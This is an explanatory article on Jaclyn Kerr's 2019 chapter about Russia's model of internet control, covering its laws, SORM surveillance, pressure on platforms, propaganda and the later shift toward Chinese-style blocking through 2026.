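# Jaclyn Kerr's "The Russian Model of Digital Control and Its Significance"

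## The chapter, its author and the question it answers

"The Russian Model of Digital Control and Its Significance" is a short study by the political scientist Jaclyn Kerr of how the Russian government controls the internet. Air University Press, which belongs to the US Air Force, published it in October 2019. Kerr bases her argument on a contrast with China, whose Great Firewall filters internet traffic nationwide and automatically blocks whole classes of content. She writes that Russia blocked rather little and relied instead on vague laws, surveillance, the punishment of a few conspicuous offenders, pressure that officials could deny, and a great deal of propaganda. She thought many governments would find this approach easier to copy than China's. She expected Russia to use artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, more to persuade than to block.

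The study is chapter 8 (pages 62–74) of *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019), a 27-chapter collection by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, edited by Nicholas Wright. The collection grew out of a Pentagon white paper, *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, also by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, which the Joint Staff's Strategic Multilayer Assessment branch sponsored and issued in December 2018. Its intended readers were American policymakers and military planners. That may be why Kerr, after describing control inside Russia, discusses Russian information operations abroad, meaning organised efforts to sway opinion or decisions by spreading, leaking or distorting information.

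Kerr has a degree in mathematics and Slavic languages from Stanford, and then worked as a software engineer at Symantec and at a Comcast subsidiary, according to the Brookings Institution's *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, a CV that runs to 2020. Her 2016 Georgetown doctorate was on internet regulation and protest movements under authoritarian rule. She wrote the chapter at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory. CISAC's *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, her profile at a Stanford security research centre, lists her at the laboratory from 2016 to 2019, working on cybersecurity and information conflict. She joined the National Defense University in 2020 and, according to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, became a professor there in 2025.

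### The book's thesis

Wright supplies the framework for the collection. He writes that for decades most observers believed a large industrial country could make its citizens rich only through liberal democracy. AI might break that link by letting a government monitor and steer its population so cheaply and selectively that control no longer ruins the economy. Wright calls this plausible but does not predict that it will work. He thinks the plausibility matters because a government that wants to organise a society needs a believable story about the future, and other governments may adopt the same story.

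Wright sorts governments into three types, each now acquiring a digital form, meaning one that depends on digital technology to function as it does. A digital authoritarian state, such as China, governs from above regardless of popular consent. A digital democracy, such as the United States, keeps competitive elections and legal checks on what the state may do with data. A digital hybrid regime, such as Russia, mixes the two, with contested elections but many restrictions on taking part in them. He thinks AI suits the authoritarian type best.

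He and his contributors do not use these labels consistently. Kerr's chapter on the hybrid case is in a part headed "Digital Authoritarianism", and she writes of "digital authoritarian models" when she discusses the future. The inconsistency matters because her explanation of Russian restraint depends on Russia still being a hybrid, with something to lose by censoring openly.

### Three versions of the text

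Kerr's text exists in three versions. The laboratory's copy, *The Russian Model of Internet Control and Its Significance* by Kerr (2018), is dated 21 December 2018 and has no references. The white paper from the same month has "Digital" in the title, a full set of references and a corrected list of laws, so those changes date from 2018. The 2019 chapter is mostly a copy-edit of the white paper.

One of the changes is substantial. In the body of the laboratory version, Kerr wrote that Russia shaped public opinion "without resort to universal censorship". In the white paper and the book, she wrote instead that Russia "so far" did not censor as pervasively as China. This presents the limits on censorship as Russia's practice at the time, which could change, rather than as a feature of the model. Kerr kept the older phrase in the abstract, however, so the claim there is firmer than the one in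 the body. The later abstracts also omit the laboratory version's caveat that Russia's approach was not always consistent or successful, though it remains in the body.

Kerr's corrections to her account of the laws mostly change dates and storage periods. In the laboratory version, she placed the duty to give the government access to encrypted services in a 2014 anti-terrorism package and gave a single three-year period for storing users' data. In the later versions, she dates the encryption duty to 2016 and gives separate storage periods for the content of communications (six months) and for metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when (three years).

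The copy-edit for the book introduced one claim that Kerr may not have intended. In the white paper, propaganda "efforts" plant rival explanations of events such as the shooting down of flight MH17, whereas in the book "government agents" plant them. Kerr argues that outsiders can seldom prove the government's part in such techniques, so the edited sentence attributes more to the government than the original did.

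### Why a hybrid regime does not simply censor

Kerr opens the chapter with the belief, common around 2010, that the internet would gradually weaken authoritarian rule. The political scientist Larry Diamond had called such tools "liberation technologies". The most closed states responded early, and began to censor heavily and openly as more of their citizens went online and filtering equipment became affordable.

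Hybrid regimes were in a harder position. Kerr uses the term for nondemocratic governments that rest part of their legitimacy, at home and abroad, on democratic institutions and legal rights. Citizens may catch such a government rigging elections, and critics can cite its own constitution against it. The internet made it easier to spread evidence of fraud or corruption and to call protests. But if the government openly blocked its critics, it would break the rules it relied on appearing to follow, and it might give protesters another grievance.

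These governments already had offline methods for such situations. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way distinguish high-intensity coercion, such as violent repression and overt abuse of rights, from low-intensity coercion. In *Information, Security, and Authoritarian Stability*, Kerr (2018) describes low-intensity coercion as subtle, quasi-legal and deniable pressure, which is less likely to provoke condemnation abroad or reduce support for the government at home. She notes that the online equivalent was not obvious at first.

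Ronald Deibert and Rafal Rohozinski, founders of the OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet filtering, had seen it taking shape in the former Soviet Union. *Access Controlled*, by Deibert, Palfrey and colleagues, defines first-generation controls as firewalls at the gateways of a national network, as in China. Deibert and Rohozinski (2010) found that only two members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics, pursued wide national filtering as a matter of policy. Governments elsewhere in the region denied access in better hidden and often temporary ways.

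These methods are called "next-generation" controls. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, Kerr (2014) lists them from Deibert and Rohozinski's work: legal measures, informal requests, outsourcing, blocking timed to a sensitive moment, attacks by patriotic hackers, and targeted surveillance, sometimes with malicious software. When a flood of junk traffic takes down an opposition website during an election, the outage looks like a technical failure, and the site comes back afterward. In *Liberation vs. Control*, which Kerr cites repeatedly, Deibert and Rohozinski write that many such controls are meant to induce compliance, which a filter alone does not do.

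Legal threats work in much the same way. An OpenNet Initiative author described in Index on Censorship how some officials cite an old or rarely enforced rule after the fact to justify removing material, and thought the threat could suppress more than passive filtering does. The author experienced this at the Internet Governance Forum in Egypt, where United Nations officials asked the group to take down a banner for *Access Controlled*.

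### The digital dictator's dilemma

This reasoning rests on an idea known as the digital dictator's dilemma. Kerr does not use the phrase in the chapter, but she was giving talks under that title by 2013 and set the idea out most fully in her 2014 seminar paper. She traces it to Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma". A king who grants freedoms may find his subjects asking for more until he loses the throne. If he represses them instead, they may eventually revolt and take his life as well. A ruler who leaves the internet open lets people discover shared grievances, get round state media and organise quickly. Restricting it reduces investment and growth in the technology sector, harms the ruler's reputation abroad, and possibly weakens his support at home.

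Writers who used the idea had made opposite forecasts. Some pointed to Singapore and China as proof that tight control could be worthwhile, while others expected its drawbacks to undermine it. Kerr answered that the balance of benefits and drawbacks differs from country to country. She listed six domestic factors, which yield 64 combinations if each takes only two values, then narrowed them to the three she thought mattered most: regime type, the share of people online, and the level of recent protest. She expected closed states with many internet users to censor most strictly, and hybrid regimes with many users to prefer controls they could deny.

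She thought large protests might push a hybrid regime out of that position and into blunt censorship. This would often mark the end of its commitment to looking democratic and a wider move towards closed authoritarianism, in her view. Her example was Russia, whose internet policy was hardening before and during the Crimea crisis of 2014.

This seems to conflict with the chapter, which uses Russia as the model case of limited blocking. The two accounts are compatible if the hardening after 2012 stopped well short of China's system, as Kerr maintains. Still, by 2014 she had reason to think Russia's restraint might be temporary, and the cautious "so far" in the later text is consistent with that concern.

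Kerr has doubts about the dilemma too. In her 2018 article she calls it a "useful fiction". It treats a government as one well-informed person making a choice, but ministries, security services, companies and hackers may all act without much central direction, and states copy their neighbours. It also focuses on how much a state restricts the internet, although states may differ more in their methods. Kerr (2023), in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, warns that the model can be "overly reductionist" but defends it when researchers can see little of how a government decides.

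Kerr herself raises the most serious doubt about her explanation as it applies to Russia. She concedes that the Russian approach sometimes seems to owe as much to conflicting inclinations inside the government, or to a failure to build stronger censorship, as to any wish to look democratic. This is a problem for her explanation because, until the equipment improves, a government that can't build a Great Firewall behaves the same way as one that doesn't want one.

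### Russian internet policy before 2012

In Kerr's account, the Russian government worried about the internet from early on but left it mostly uncensored for more than a decade. A 1995 law let the Federal Security Service, a successor to the Soviet KGB, monitor private communications, and in 1998 the government extended its interception system, SORM, to internet traffic. From 1998 Russia also submitted resolutions on information security to the United Nations almost every year, which were as much about content crossing borders as about attacks on computers.

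The submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, and the media coverage was very damaging to the government. On 9 September Vladimir Putin, then in his first year as president, signed an Information Security Doctrine that declared support for free speech and free media but also treated flows of information as a possible threat to national security. His Security Council had drafted it, probably starting before the sinking, so the disaster may explain the doctrine's timing better than its content.

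The government also showed real restraint. In December 1999 Putin, still prime minister, met bloggers and directors of internet service providers. Under pressure from them, he rejected a plan for more centralised control of the internet and promised to consult them before further decisions. Some consultation continued through the 2000s. The Russian internet, or Runet, became a lively forum for public argument with little or no censorship, even as the government tightened its control of mainstream media and civic groups. Deibert and Rohozinski likewise found it "thriving" in 2010. Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, toured Silicon Valley, used social media heavily, and promoted internet businesses as part of his plan to modernise the economy, which gave the government an economic reason to leave the network open.

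Even so, the Runet was never free of manipulation. Kerr reports that pro-government attackers overloaded opposition and independent media websites around the elections of 2008–09 and 2011–12. In 2011, the opposition leader Boris Nemtsov's private phone calls appeared online. People with links to Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, phoned and harassed contributors to Alexei Navalny's anti-corruption organisation.

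The turning point came in the winter of 2011–12, when the White Ribbon movement, a broad coalition, protested against electoral fraud and corruption. Social media helped bring out the crowds. Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, and by that November Russia had a national blacklist of websites. Pigman (2018), in *Reining in the Runet*, dates the Kremlin's drive for control to the same period and attributes it to both the Arab Spring and the Russian demonstrations. He groups the measures that followed into four strategies: restricting access to content, limiting anonymity, threatening users with punishment, and drowning out dissent with covertly produced material.

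Internet use grew, mass protests followed, and then the government tightened control, which fits the dilemma. This sequence does not show how much the protests alone contributed to the tighter control, because the presidency also changed within months of them. Putin replaced Medvedev, who had courted Silicon Valley, and Kerr recalls that by 2014 Putin was calling the internet a "CIA project".

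## How the Russian model works in Kerr's account

The controls Kerr describes support one another, and each would be fairly weak alone. Police can't prosecute anyone for an anonymous post until they find out who wrote it, which is much easier if the company holding the data cooperates. A company is more likely to cooperate if officials have legal grounds to shut it down. Propaganda then meets less opposition, because some of the most prominent critics have gone quiet or lost their platforms.

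### Laws and selective enforcement

The 2012 law created a register of banned web pages under Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. The register at first covered child abuse images, illegal drugs and suicide. When Roskomnadzor lists a page, the company hosting it has 24 hours to tell the owner to remove the material. If the owner does not, the host must remove it or restrict access, and if the material stays up, internet providers must block it.

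Later laws added more categories and duties. The table compares Kerr's list with Human Rights Watch's *Online and On All Fronts* (2017), which draws on legal documents and more than 50 interviews.

| Law | Main requirement | Kerr's date | Human Rights Watch's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-piracy law | Makes online intermediaries liable for pirated material | 2013 | – |
| "LGBT propaganda" law | Bans material for under-18s that presents same-sex relationships as normal | 2014 | 2013 |
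| Lugovoi law | Allows immediate blocking of calls to riots, extremism or unauthorised gatherings | 2014 | December 2013 |
| Bloggers' Law | Makes bloggers with over 3,000 daily readers register and follow media rules | Summer 2014 | April 2014 |
| Data storage law | Keeps Russians' personal data on servers in Russia | 2014, in force from 2015 | In force September 2015 |
| Yarovaya amendments | Make companies store communications and help decode encrypted messages | 2016 | July 2016 |

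The differences in dates are small and do not affect Kerr's argument. However, she omits the repeal of the Bloggers' Law. According to *Half-Hearted Inception, Miserable Existence, and the Untimely Death of the Bloggers' Register* (2019), Russia repealed it in the second half of 2017, two years before the book appeared.

Kerr makes a more serious mistake about the Lugovoi law. She writes that it permitted immediate blocking "on court order", but the law did not require one. The Prosecutor General or a deputy could send a request directly to Roskomnadzor, according to both Human Rights Watch and the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020). Kerr's own name for the law, the "Law on Pre-Trial Blocking of Websites", also suggests that no court order was needed, and her laboratory version does not mention one. The mistake matters because she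 describes the Russian approach as legalistic, while this law let a prosecutor have an opposition website blocked before any judge had reviewed the case.

Prosecutors did this in March 2014, during the Crimea crisis. They complained that three opposition sites, Grani.ru, Kasparov.ru and Ej.ru, showed a "uniform thematic trend" in covering unlawful events. Roskomnadzor blocked all three the next day without telling the owners which pages were at fault. Kasparov.ru guessed that one picture was the problem, replaced it and asked Roskomnadzor to restore access, but got no reply. Moscow courts later upheld the blocks. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that they violated the owners' freedom of expression.

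This case helps explain how laws that Kerr calls "almost never systematically enforced" can still deter people. An editor who has to guess what is illegal will probably avoid a much wider range of subjects than one who knows exactly. Social networks and hosting companies have even more reason to be careful, because they gain almost nothing from keeping any one post up and could lose their Russian business over it.

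Prosecutions of individual users were rare but could be severe. Human Rights Watch, citing the SOVA Center, a Russian research group, reports that courts convicted 216 social media users of extremism offences in 2015, up from 30 in 2010. Russia had about 100 million internet users, so the 2015 figure was roughly two convictions per million. A court in Tomsk sentenced one blogger to five years in prison for videos and posts that included criticism of Russia's intervention in Ukraine. Another court gave Ruslan Sokolovsky, aged 22, a suspended sentence of three and a half years, later reduced, over videos that included one of him playing Pokémon GO in a church. News of such cases can reach far more people than the police could prosecute. Human Rights Watch found that Russians were increasingly unsure what they could safely post, although interviews can't measure how many stopped posting.

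Kerr also writes that the government used the blacklist "parsimoniously", which seems inconsistent with the number of blocked sites. By July 2018 the government had blocked more than 100,000 sites and 4 million pages, according to PEN International's *Russia's Strident Stifling of Free Speech 2012-2018* (2018). Some of this was material that most countries ban, such as child abuse images, but Roskomsvoboda, a Russian internet freedom group, thought most of the blocking was unlawful. Kerr's claim is more plausible as a comparison with China, because Human Rights Watch also described Russian blocking as ad hoc rather than systematic. It noted, however, that blocking had become more widespread since 2012.

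### How SORM works

In the United States and Western Europe, police normally intercept communications by taking a court order to the phone or internet company, which supplies what the order covers. Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) can intercept communications directly using equipment known as SORM, as Privacy International's *Lawful interception* explains.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) describes the rules for mobile phone networks in detail:

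- The phone company installs interception equipment on its network and connects it to a remote terminal run by the security service.
- An officer at the terminal selects a subscriber, and the equipment must be able to start intercepting within 30 seconds.
- The officer can collect everything, including the content of calls and messages, or only data such as numbers called, times and locations.
- The equipment must not keep a log of whose communications the officers intercept.

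Russian law requires a court order for interception, but the phone company does not see it. In 2000 Russia's Supreme Court struck down a rule that excused the security services from showing such orders, and the communications ministry repealed it. The ministry wrote in 2006 that the repeal did not oblige anyone to inform the companies or give them a copy of the order, so a company could not check that officers were complying with the law. The European Court found that the system violated the right to private life. It saw a high risk of abuse where agencies had direct access, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court* (2016).

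SORM-2, the 1998 extension to the internet, works in a similar way. Kerr writes in her 2018 article that internet providers pay for a "black box" on their networks and a separate cable to the local FSB office. SORM-2 reached only traffic passing through providers. Kerr writes that an August 2014 decree also made social media platforms install monitoring equipment. She dates the announcement of SORM-3 to the same year and says it was to store all communications and track particular users and internet addresses. Recorded Future's *Tracking Deployment of Russian Surveillance Technologies in Central Asia and Latin America* (2025) describes SORM-3 as a searchable, long-term database of traffic and subscriber records.

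Storage makes surveillance more useful for selective enforcement because officers don't need to know in advance whom to watch, as they do with live interception. They can wait until someone organises a protest and then look back at that person's contacts and messages. The 2016 amendments set retention periods of six months for content and three years for metadata, although messaging services such as Telegram have to keep metadata for only one year, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

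In practice, SORM coverage was incomplete. *Can Russia's SORM Weather the Sanctions Storm?* (Wilde, 2023) cites an investigation that found over 450 SORM-related violations by more than 200 providers and individuals in 2016–17. Small companies often could not afford the equipment, and independent ones delayed installing it or did the minimum.

Kerr admits that it is not always clear how much the government uses the data it collects, or for what. The ban on logs makes this very hard to find out, even for a court. Individual cases provide some evidence. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Klimova and Others v. Russia*, the security services had collected data from a social network about one applicant and an online community she ran, as part of "LGBT propaganda" proceedings. The court found that collecting so much personal data could have a chilling effect.

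The FSB's legal powers have grown since Kerr wrote. Wilde writes that in 2020 it began demanding remote access to all user data. Meduza reports in *Russia's surveillance expansion isn't really about telecoms anymore* that since April 2026 the FSB has been able to demand free copies of any organisation's databases, except those it already gets through SORM.

### Pressure on companies: Durov and VKontakte

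Pavel Durov founded and ran VKontakte, Russia's most popular social network, which had close to 250 million users across the former Soviet Union. In March 2014 the Prosecutor General's office told the company to close a group run by Alexei Navalny and threatened to block the whole network if it refused. In April Durov revealed that the FSB had demanded personal data on the organisers of 39 groups allegedly linked to Euromaidan, the protest movement in Ukraine. He publicly rejected political censorship, lost his job within days and left Russia.

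Kerr writes that VKontakte fired Durov and that he had to sell his shares, leaving businessmen close to the Kremlin as majority owners. Human Rights Watch says he resigned under pressure. Either way, the government got a more compliant VKontakte without blocking it, and outsiders could see the change as a dispute between shareholders. The public evidence about the government's demands comes largely from Durov.

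His departure also shows how company ownership supports the other controls. Experts told Human Rights Watch that VKontakte's new managers regularly shared user information with the security services. They thought this was the main reason most people charged with extremism over online posts between 2014 and 2017 were VKontakte users. They may overstate the effect of the takeover, because the country's most popular network would probably account for many of the cases anyway.

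News organisations faced similar pressure to replace their staff. In 2014 the news site Lenta.ru dismissed its chief editor after the site linked to material that officials considered extremist, and almost all of her colleagues resigned. The business news company RBC parted with three senior editors in May 2016, after investigating the wealth of Putin's family and associates. Police had raided its offices in the first half of that year. A former RBC reporter told Human Rights Watch that the company still did solid investigative work but no longer covered Putin's family and inner circle.

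Foreign companies were harder to control in this way. Russia blocked LinkedIn in November 2016 for failing to store Russians' data in the country. It did not block Facebook or Google, even though Putin's internet adviser accused them of "systematically" ignoring the same law. An associate of Navalny thought the LinkedIn block was a warning to them. In 2018, Russia tried and failed to block Durov's next company, the messaging service Telegram, after it refused to hand over its encryption keys.

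### Propaganda and deniable attacks

A great deal of critical material stayed online despite laws, surveillance and pressure on companies. Kerr argues that the government dealt with much of this material by competing with it, so that the internet still seemed fairly free. When Putin was asked in April 2017 whether Russia would build a Chinese-style firewall, he replied that the authorities had "not banned everything".

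Youth groups, independent hackers, bloggers and hired video producers outside the government did much of this work. Some made fashionable pro-Putin videos for young people, while others took money to disrupt political discussions. Networks of automated accounts, or bots, could add volume. Kerr's account of this work also includes leaks, such as those of Nemtsov's phone calls, and the junk-traffic attacks that pass for technical failures. Because outsiders did the work, it was hard to prove that an official had ordered it.

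Kerr describes several ways to weaken criticism without removing it:

- **Offering many rival explanations.** After a missile brought down flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, a confused reader might conclude that nobody could know who was responsible. Kerr gives the chemical attacks in Syria as another example.
- **Diluting a discussion.** Accounts can fill a political hashtag with entertaining, apolitical posts, so that people who search for it find less of the criticism.
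- **Making ambiguous jokes.** Supporters and opponents may both share something that could be either satire or propaganda.
- **Sending different messages to different groups.** This can worsen existing disagreements and make it harder for the groups to protest together.

Kerr's most ambitious example is Pussy Riot, a feminist punk group whose members went to prison after performing a protest in a Moscow cathedral in 2012. Most of the White Ribbon protesters were protesting about economic and political rights. Kerr thinks the Pussy Riot case and the growing pressure on LGBT groups "seemed calculated" to draw attention to the movement's less traditional members. Outrage from Western governments and campaigners increased that attention. More conservative protesters might then have felt that the movement no longer represented them. She notes that moderate protests in Moscow over peace with Ukraine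 and media freedom received little coordinated coverage of this kind.

The interpretation is plausible but speculative, because Kerr has no direct evidence of such a plan. Human Rights Watch links both campaigns to the government's promotion of "traditional values" with the Russian Orthodox Church. The government may have wanted to please conservative voters and divided the protesters as a side effect.

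This uncertainty reflects the chapter's evidence. Kerr draws on journalism, reports by rights groups and earlier research, including her own dissertation, and does not measure the effects of propaganda on opinion. Her sources give much stronger support to the claim that pro-government groups used these methods than to the claim that the methods changed people's minds. The effects of online propaganda would be difficult to separate from those of television, which was largely under state control and, according to Human Rights Watch's 2017 report, was still the news source for 52 percent of Russians.

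### From domestic control to operations abroad

Kerr thinks the model is important, first, because a government can use what it learns at home against other countries. She bases this partly on the Russian idea of "information security", which, unlike Western "cybersecurity", covers content as well as computers. A foreign-backed protest campaign and a computer virus can therefore count as the same kind of threat. Kerr reports that Nikolay Bordyuzha, then head of a Russian-led military alliance, said in 2010 that "information can be a weapon" as he announced plans to close 2,000 websites. Officials who believe that foreign information could bring down their government have a reason to use information against other governments.

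Kerr finds this reasoning in a 2013 article by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's general staff. Gerasimov wrote that states increasingly pursued strategic goals through political, economic, informational and humanitarian means, combined with the "protest potential of the population". He put the ratio of non-military to military measures at four to one. In Kerr's reading, he also wanted Russia to use such methods, which might let it exploit the weaknesses of stronger opponents with little fighting.

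One objection is that Gerasimov's article mainly described what he took to be Western practice. Kerr says that it focused on events like the Arab Spring and discussed threats to Russia. If so, it is weak evidence of a Russian plan or of a doctrine that later operations carried out. It is still useful evidence of how a senior general saw the world, and if Kerr reads it correctly, he also called for Russia to develop similar abilities.

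The similarity between Russia's methods at home and abroad gives Kerr's argument better support. Russia's operations abroad also combined leaks, junk traffic, false accounts and outside helpers. The Internet Research Agency in Saint Petersburg paid people to post under false identities. The leak of hacked material from the US Democratic National Committee resembled the earlier leak of Nemtsov's calls, but on a much larger scale. Kerr thinks democracies may be especially vulnerable to such methods, contrary to the Cold War belief that open societies have less to fear from foreign information. She says only that digital tools can achieve large effects quickly and cheaply "at least in theory", and notes that some operations work better than others.

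Russia's methods at home and abroad are similar, but this does not show that it developed them at home first. Kerr dates attacks on Russian opposition websites to the elections of 2008–09, but lists operations against Estonia in 2007 among the early foreign examples. She also traces the foreign operations to Soviet "active measures", a tradition of covert influence much older than the Russian internet. The security services and their helpers probably learned from both domestic and foreign operations.

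## Russia and China compared: do they still differ, and which is copied?

Kerr says little about how Chinese censorship works, but Valentin Weber of Oxford University describes it more fully in Chapter 9 of the collection. He describes a mix of human and automated filtering that removes posts soon after they appear. On Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, he reports that a largely automated system deleted 30 percent of contentious posts within 5 to 30 minutes and 90 percent within a day. Private companies did much of the censoring, and one of them, Bytedance, employed 6,000 censors. Weber thought the Russian government mainly tried to frighten people out of posting such material, and then to overwhelm whatever they posted anyway.

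Russian and Chinese methods overlapped more than Robert Morgus of the think tank New America implies in chapter 11, where he writes that China relies increasingly on code and Russia on law. Weber notes that China also has strict laws and, by some counts, two million paid commentators who post in support of the Communist Party. Morgus himself notes that the FSB inspects Russian internet traffic with software from many companies. The clearest difference in 2019 was how much each country blocked, but that gap has since become much smaller.

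### Choice or lack of means

Kerr warned that the Russian model "should not be reified", meaning that readers should not treat it as a finished design. She left open whether it would converge with China's. That depends partly on why Russia blocked so little. If the only reason was a lack of equipment, Russia would probably block more once it had some.

Russia's failed attempt to block Telegram in 2018 suggests that it lacked the necessary equipment. Kerr writes that Roskomnadzor ordered the block in April, and that it temporarily cut off countless other popular sites while Telegram stayed accessible.

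Part of the problem was that Roskomnadzor only kept the list of banned sites and left thousands of private internet providers to block them by whatever methods they chose. In *Decentralized Control* (2020), Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues tested this blocking with leaked copies of the list. The April 2019 copy contained 132,798 domains and 324,695 numerical internet addresses. Home internet providers consistently blocked a large share of the list, but some blocked the numerical address, some gave false answers when a browser looked up the site's name, and some searched the traffic for forbidden names. Blocking an address can cut off unrelated sites that share it, which is probably what happened in 2018.

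These providers were already censoring on a large scale with cheap, ordinary equipment, but Roskomnadzor lacked a way to block one large service cleanly and everywhere at once. The Telegram case fits Kerr's model in one respect, because the government was punishing a conspicuous offender. That it was willing to do so openly does not prove that it wanted to filter the whole internet.

### How the inspection boxes work

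Russia's sovereign internet law dates from May 2019, five months before Kerr's chapter came out. Kerr wrote most of the chapter in 2018 and does not mention the law, though Morgus warned that such plans could change the Russian model. The law made internet providers install equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the content and type of traffic and can slow, redirect or block it. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Slows Down Twitter Access* (2021) notes that this gives the state direct control over traffic. Roskomnadzor distributes the equipment and tells providers where to install it.

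Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, a study named after the boxes' Russian initials, sent test traffic from home connections in Moscow, Saint Petersburg and Krasnoyarsk. They found that three things could cause a box to block a connection:

- the name of the site, which a browser usually sends unencrypted at the start of an otherwise encrypted connection;
- the numerical address of the server at the other end;
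- the use of QUIC, a newer method of carrying web traffic.

The researchers then searched Russian networks for the boxes from outside the country. They could identify a box by its unusual way of handling data that arrives in fragments. They tested about four million Russian internet addresses and found that more than a million of them, in 650 networks, were behind at least one box. In 70 percent of these cases, the box was no more than two network steps from the user.

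China put its Great Firewall at a few choke points in the national network. That took decades and, according to Ramesh and colleagues, hundreds of millions of dollars. Russia built a nationwide system in under three years. Its equipment cost a few thousand dollars per box, according to the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019). Because the system was so quick and cheap to build, Russia could probably have started earlier, and its lack of equipment before 2019 may have been partly a choice.

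The boxes also let Roskomnadzor block sites that are not on its official register. From December 2021, for example, they blocked a server of the anonymity network Tor that was not on the register. This makes the system less legalistic than the one Kerr described, in which the government gave a legal justification for each category of banned content.

### From slowing Twitter to blocking it

On 10 March 2021, Roskomnadzor slowed Twitter, the first reported use of the boxes against a large platform. It accused the company of leaving up child pornography, extremist material, and content about suicide and drugs, according to Meduza's *Throttling Twitter traffic in Russia*. The Record's *Academics* instead attributes the slowdown to Twitter's refusal to remove tweets about pro-Navalny protests. Roskomnadzor said the slowdown affected 100 percent of mobile traffic and 50 percent of desktop traffic.

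*Throttling Twitter*, by Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, calls Roskomnadzor's slowdown of Twitter the first large-scale, targeted slowdown anywhere for censorship, but Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021) says Turkey had already used the same approach. Slowing a site is usually easier to deny than blocking it, because users may blame their own connection, but Roskomnadzor announced this slowdown publicly. It also had trouble controlling the effects. Soon after the announcement, the Kremlin's website and Roskomnadzor's own became slow or unavailable. Officials blamed a fault at the state-owned provider Rostelecom, while outside commentators suspected the slowdown and recalled the failed attempt to block Telegram.

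Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) uses tests that volunteers run on their own connections. It shows that internet providers began slowing Twitter on 26 February, and that by 4 March they had blocked it and begun to block Facebook. Instagram and many news sites followed, including the BBC, Deutsche Welle and Meduza. New laws punished "fake news" about the war, and people could face penalties for calling it a war.

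So the government had the boxes for about a year without blocking Facebook or Twitter. This somewhat supports the idea that it chose to hold back, although the boxes were still unreliable. The war then changed the government's motives as well as its opportunities, because it had much less reputation to protect abroad and more to fear from foreign reporting. Since the equipment and the motives changed at nearly the same time, we can't tell from the 2022 blocks which mattered more. The failed attempt in 2018 is better evidence, and it suggests that equipment mattered more than Kerr's main explanation implies.

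Kerr later moved some way towards this view. In 2023 she wrote that limited know-how, weak state capacity and the risk of public anger had sometimes held governments back from controlling the internet. Affordable censorship systems then came onto the world market, and as disagreement about internet freedom grew, governments risked less by ignoring democratic norms. She thought they were learning to control the internet in the same way they already controlled life offline. On this account, the Russian internet was open in the 2000s because control online temporarily lagged behind control offline, and Russia has since largely closed that gap.

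Kerr (2022), in *Runet’s Critical Juncture*, also describes how outsiders came close to cutting Russians off from the global internet, which Kerr considered the Kremlin's most repressive and technically difficult aim. Some companies that carry international internet traffic announced that they would stop serving Russia, and Ukraine asked the body that manages internet names to drop the ".ru" domain. Either step could have furthered that aim. Meanwhile, Russians were downloading virtual private networks (VPNs) in record numbers. VPNs get round blocks by sending traffic through servers elsewhere.

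### Restrictions by late 2026

Since 2022, Russia has extended its restrictions to YouTube, WhatsApp and Telegram. Analysts now compare Russia directly with China. For example, OSW, a Warsaw research centre, titled a 2025 report *Wielki rosyjski firewall* ("The Great Russian Firewall").

The Russian government has combined its restrictions on Telegram with older kinds of pressure. In July 2026 the FSB charged Durov in absentia with assisting terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). The state's financial monitoring agency then added him to its list of terrorists and extremists, according to CNews' *Основатель Telegram и «Вконтакте» официально объявлен экстремистом и террористом* (2026). By 4 December, Telegram owed more than 59 million roubles (about $710,000) in overdue fines, according to ComNews' *В России долги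 Telegram по штрафам превысили 59 млн руб* (2026).

Even so, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov has said that Russia is still in contact with Telegram about restoring access (Черников, *Россия продолжает переговоры о разблокировке Telegram*). CNews' *Блокировки нипочем. Рекламодатели увеличивают бюджеты в Telegram* (2026) reports that advertisers were increasing their Telegram budgets in June because the authorities had not yet begun to fine them for advertising there. They probably would not have done so if the block had driven away most of their audience.

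The government is also promoting a replacement, the messenger Max, which comes from VK, the company behind VKontakte. Major mobile carriers agreed in July to stop charging for the data Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). The European Union sanctioned VK and Max's own company the same month and described the app as full of tools for monitoring users, according to CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» попал под санкции «за шпионаж». VK тоже зацепило* (2026). Promoting Max brings Russia closer to the Chinese arrangement, in which domestic companies run the main platforms and do much of the censoring.

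Mobile internet shutdowns are a much blunter method. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, some lasting a few hours and others two or three days. The count comes from Amnezia, a VPN provider with a commercial interest in the subject. Wired connections often kept working, and one man in the Vologda region told Pedler he had resorted to changing the name of his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother. Outsiders cannot always tell a deliberate shutdown from a fault. For example, the cause was unknown when mobile and home internet failed in Moscow and St. Petersburg on the morning of 23 November, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026).

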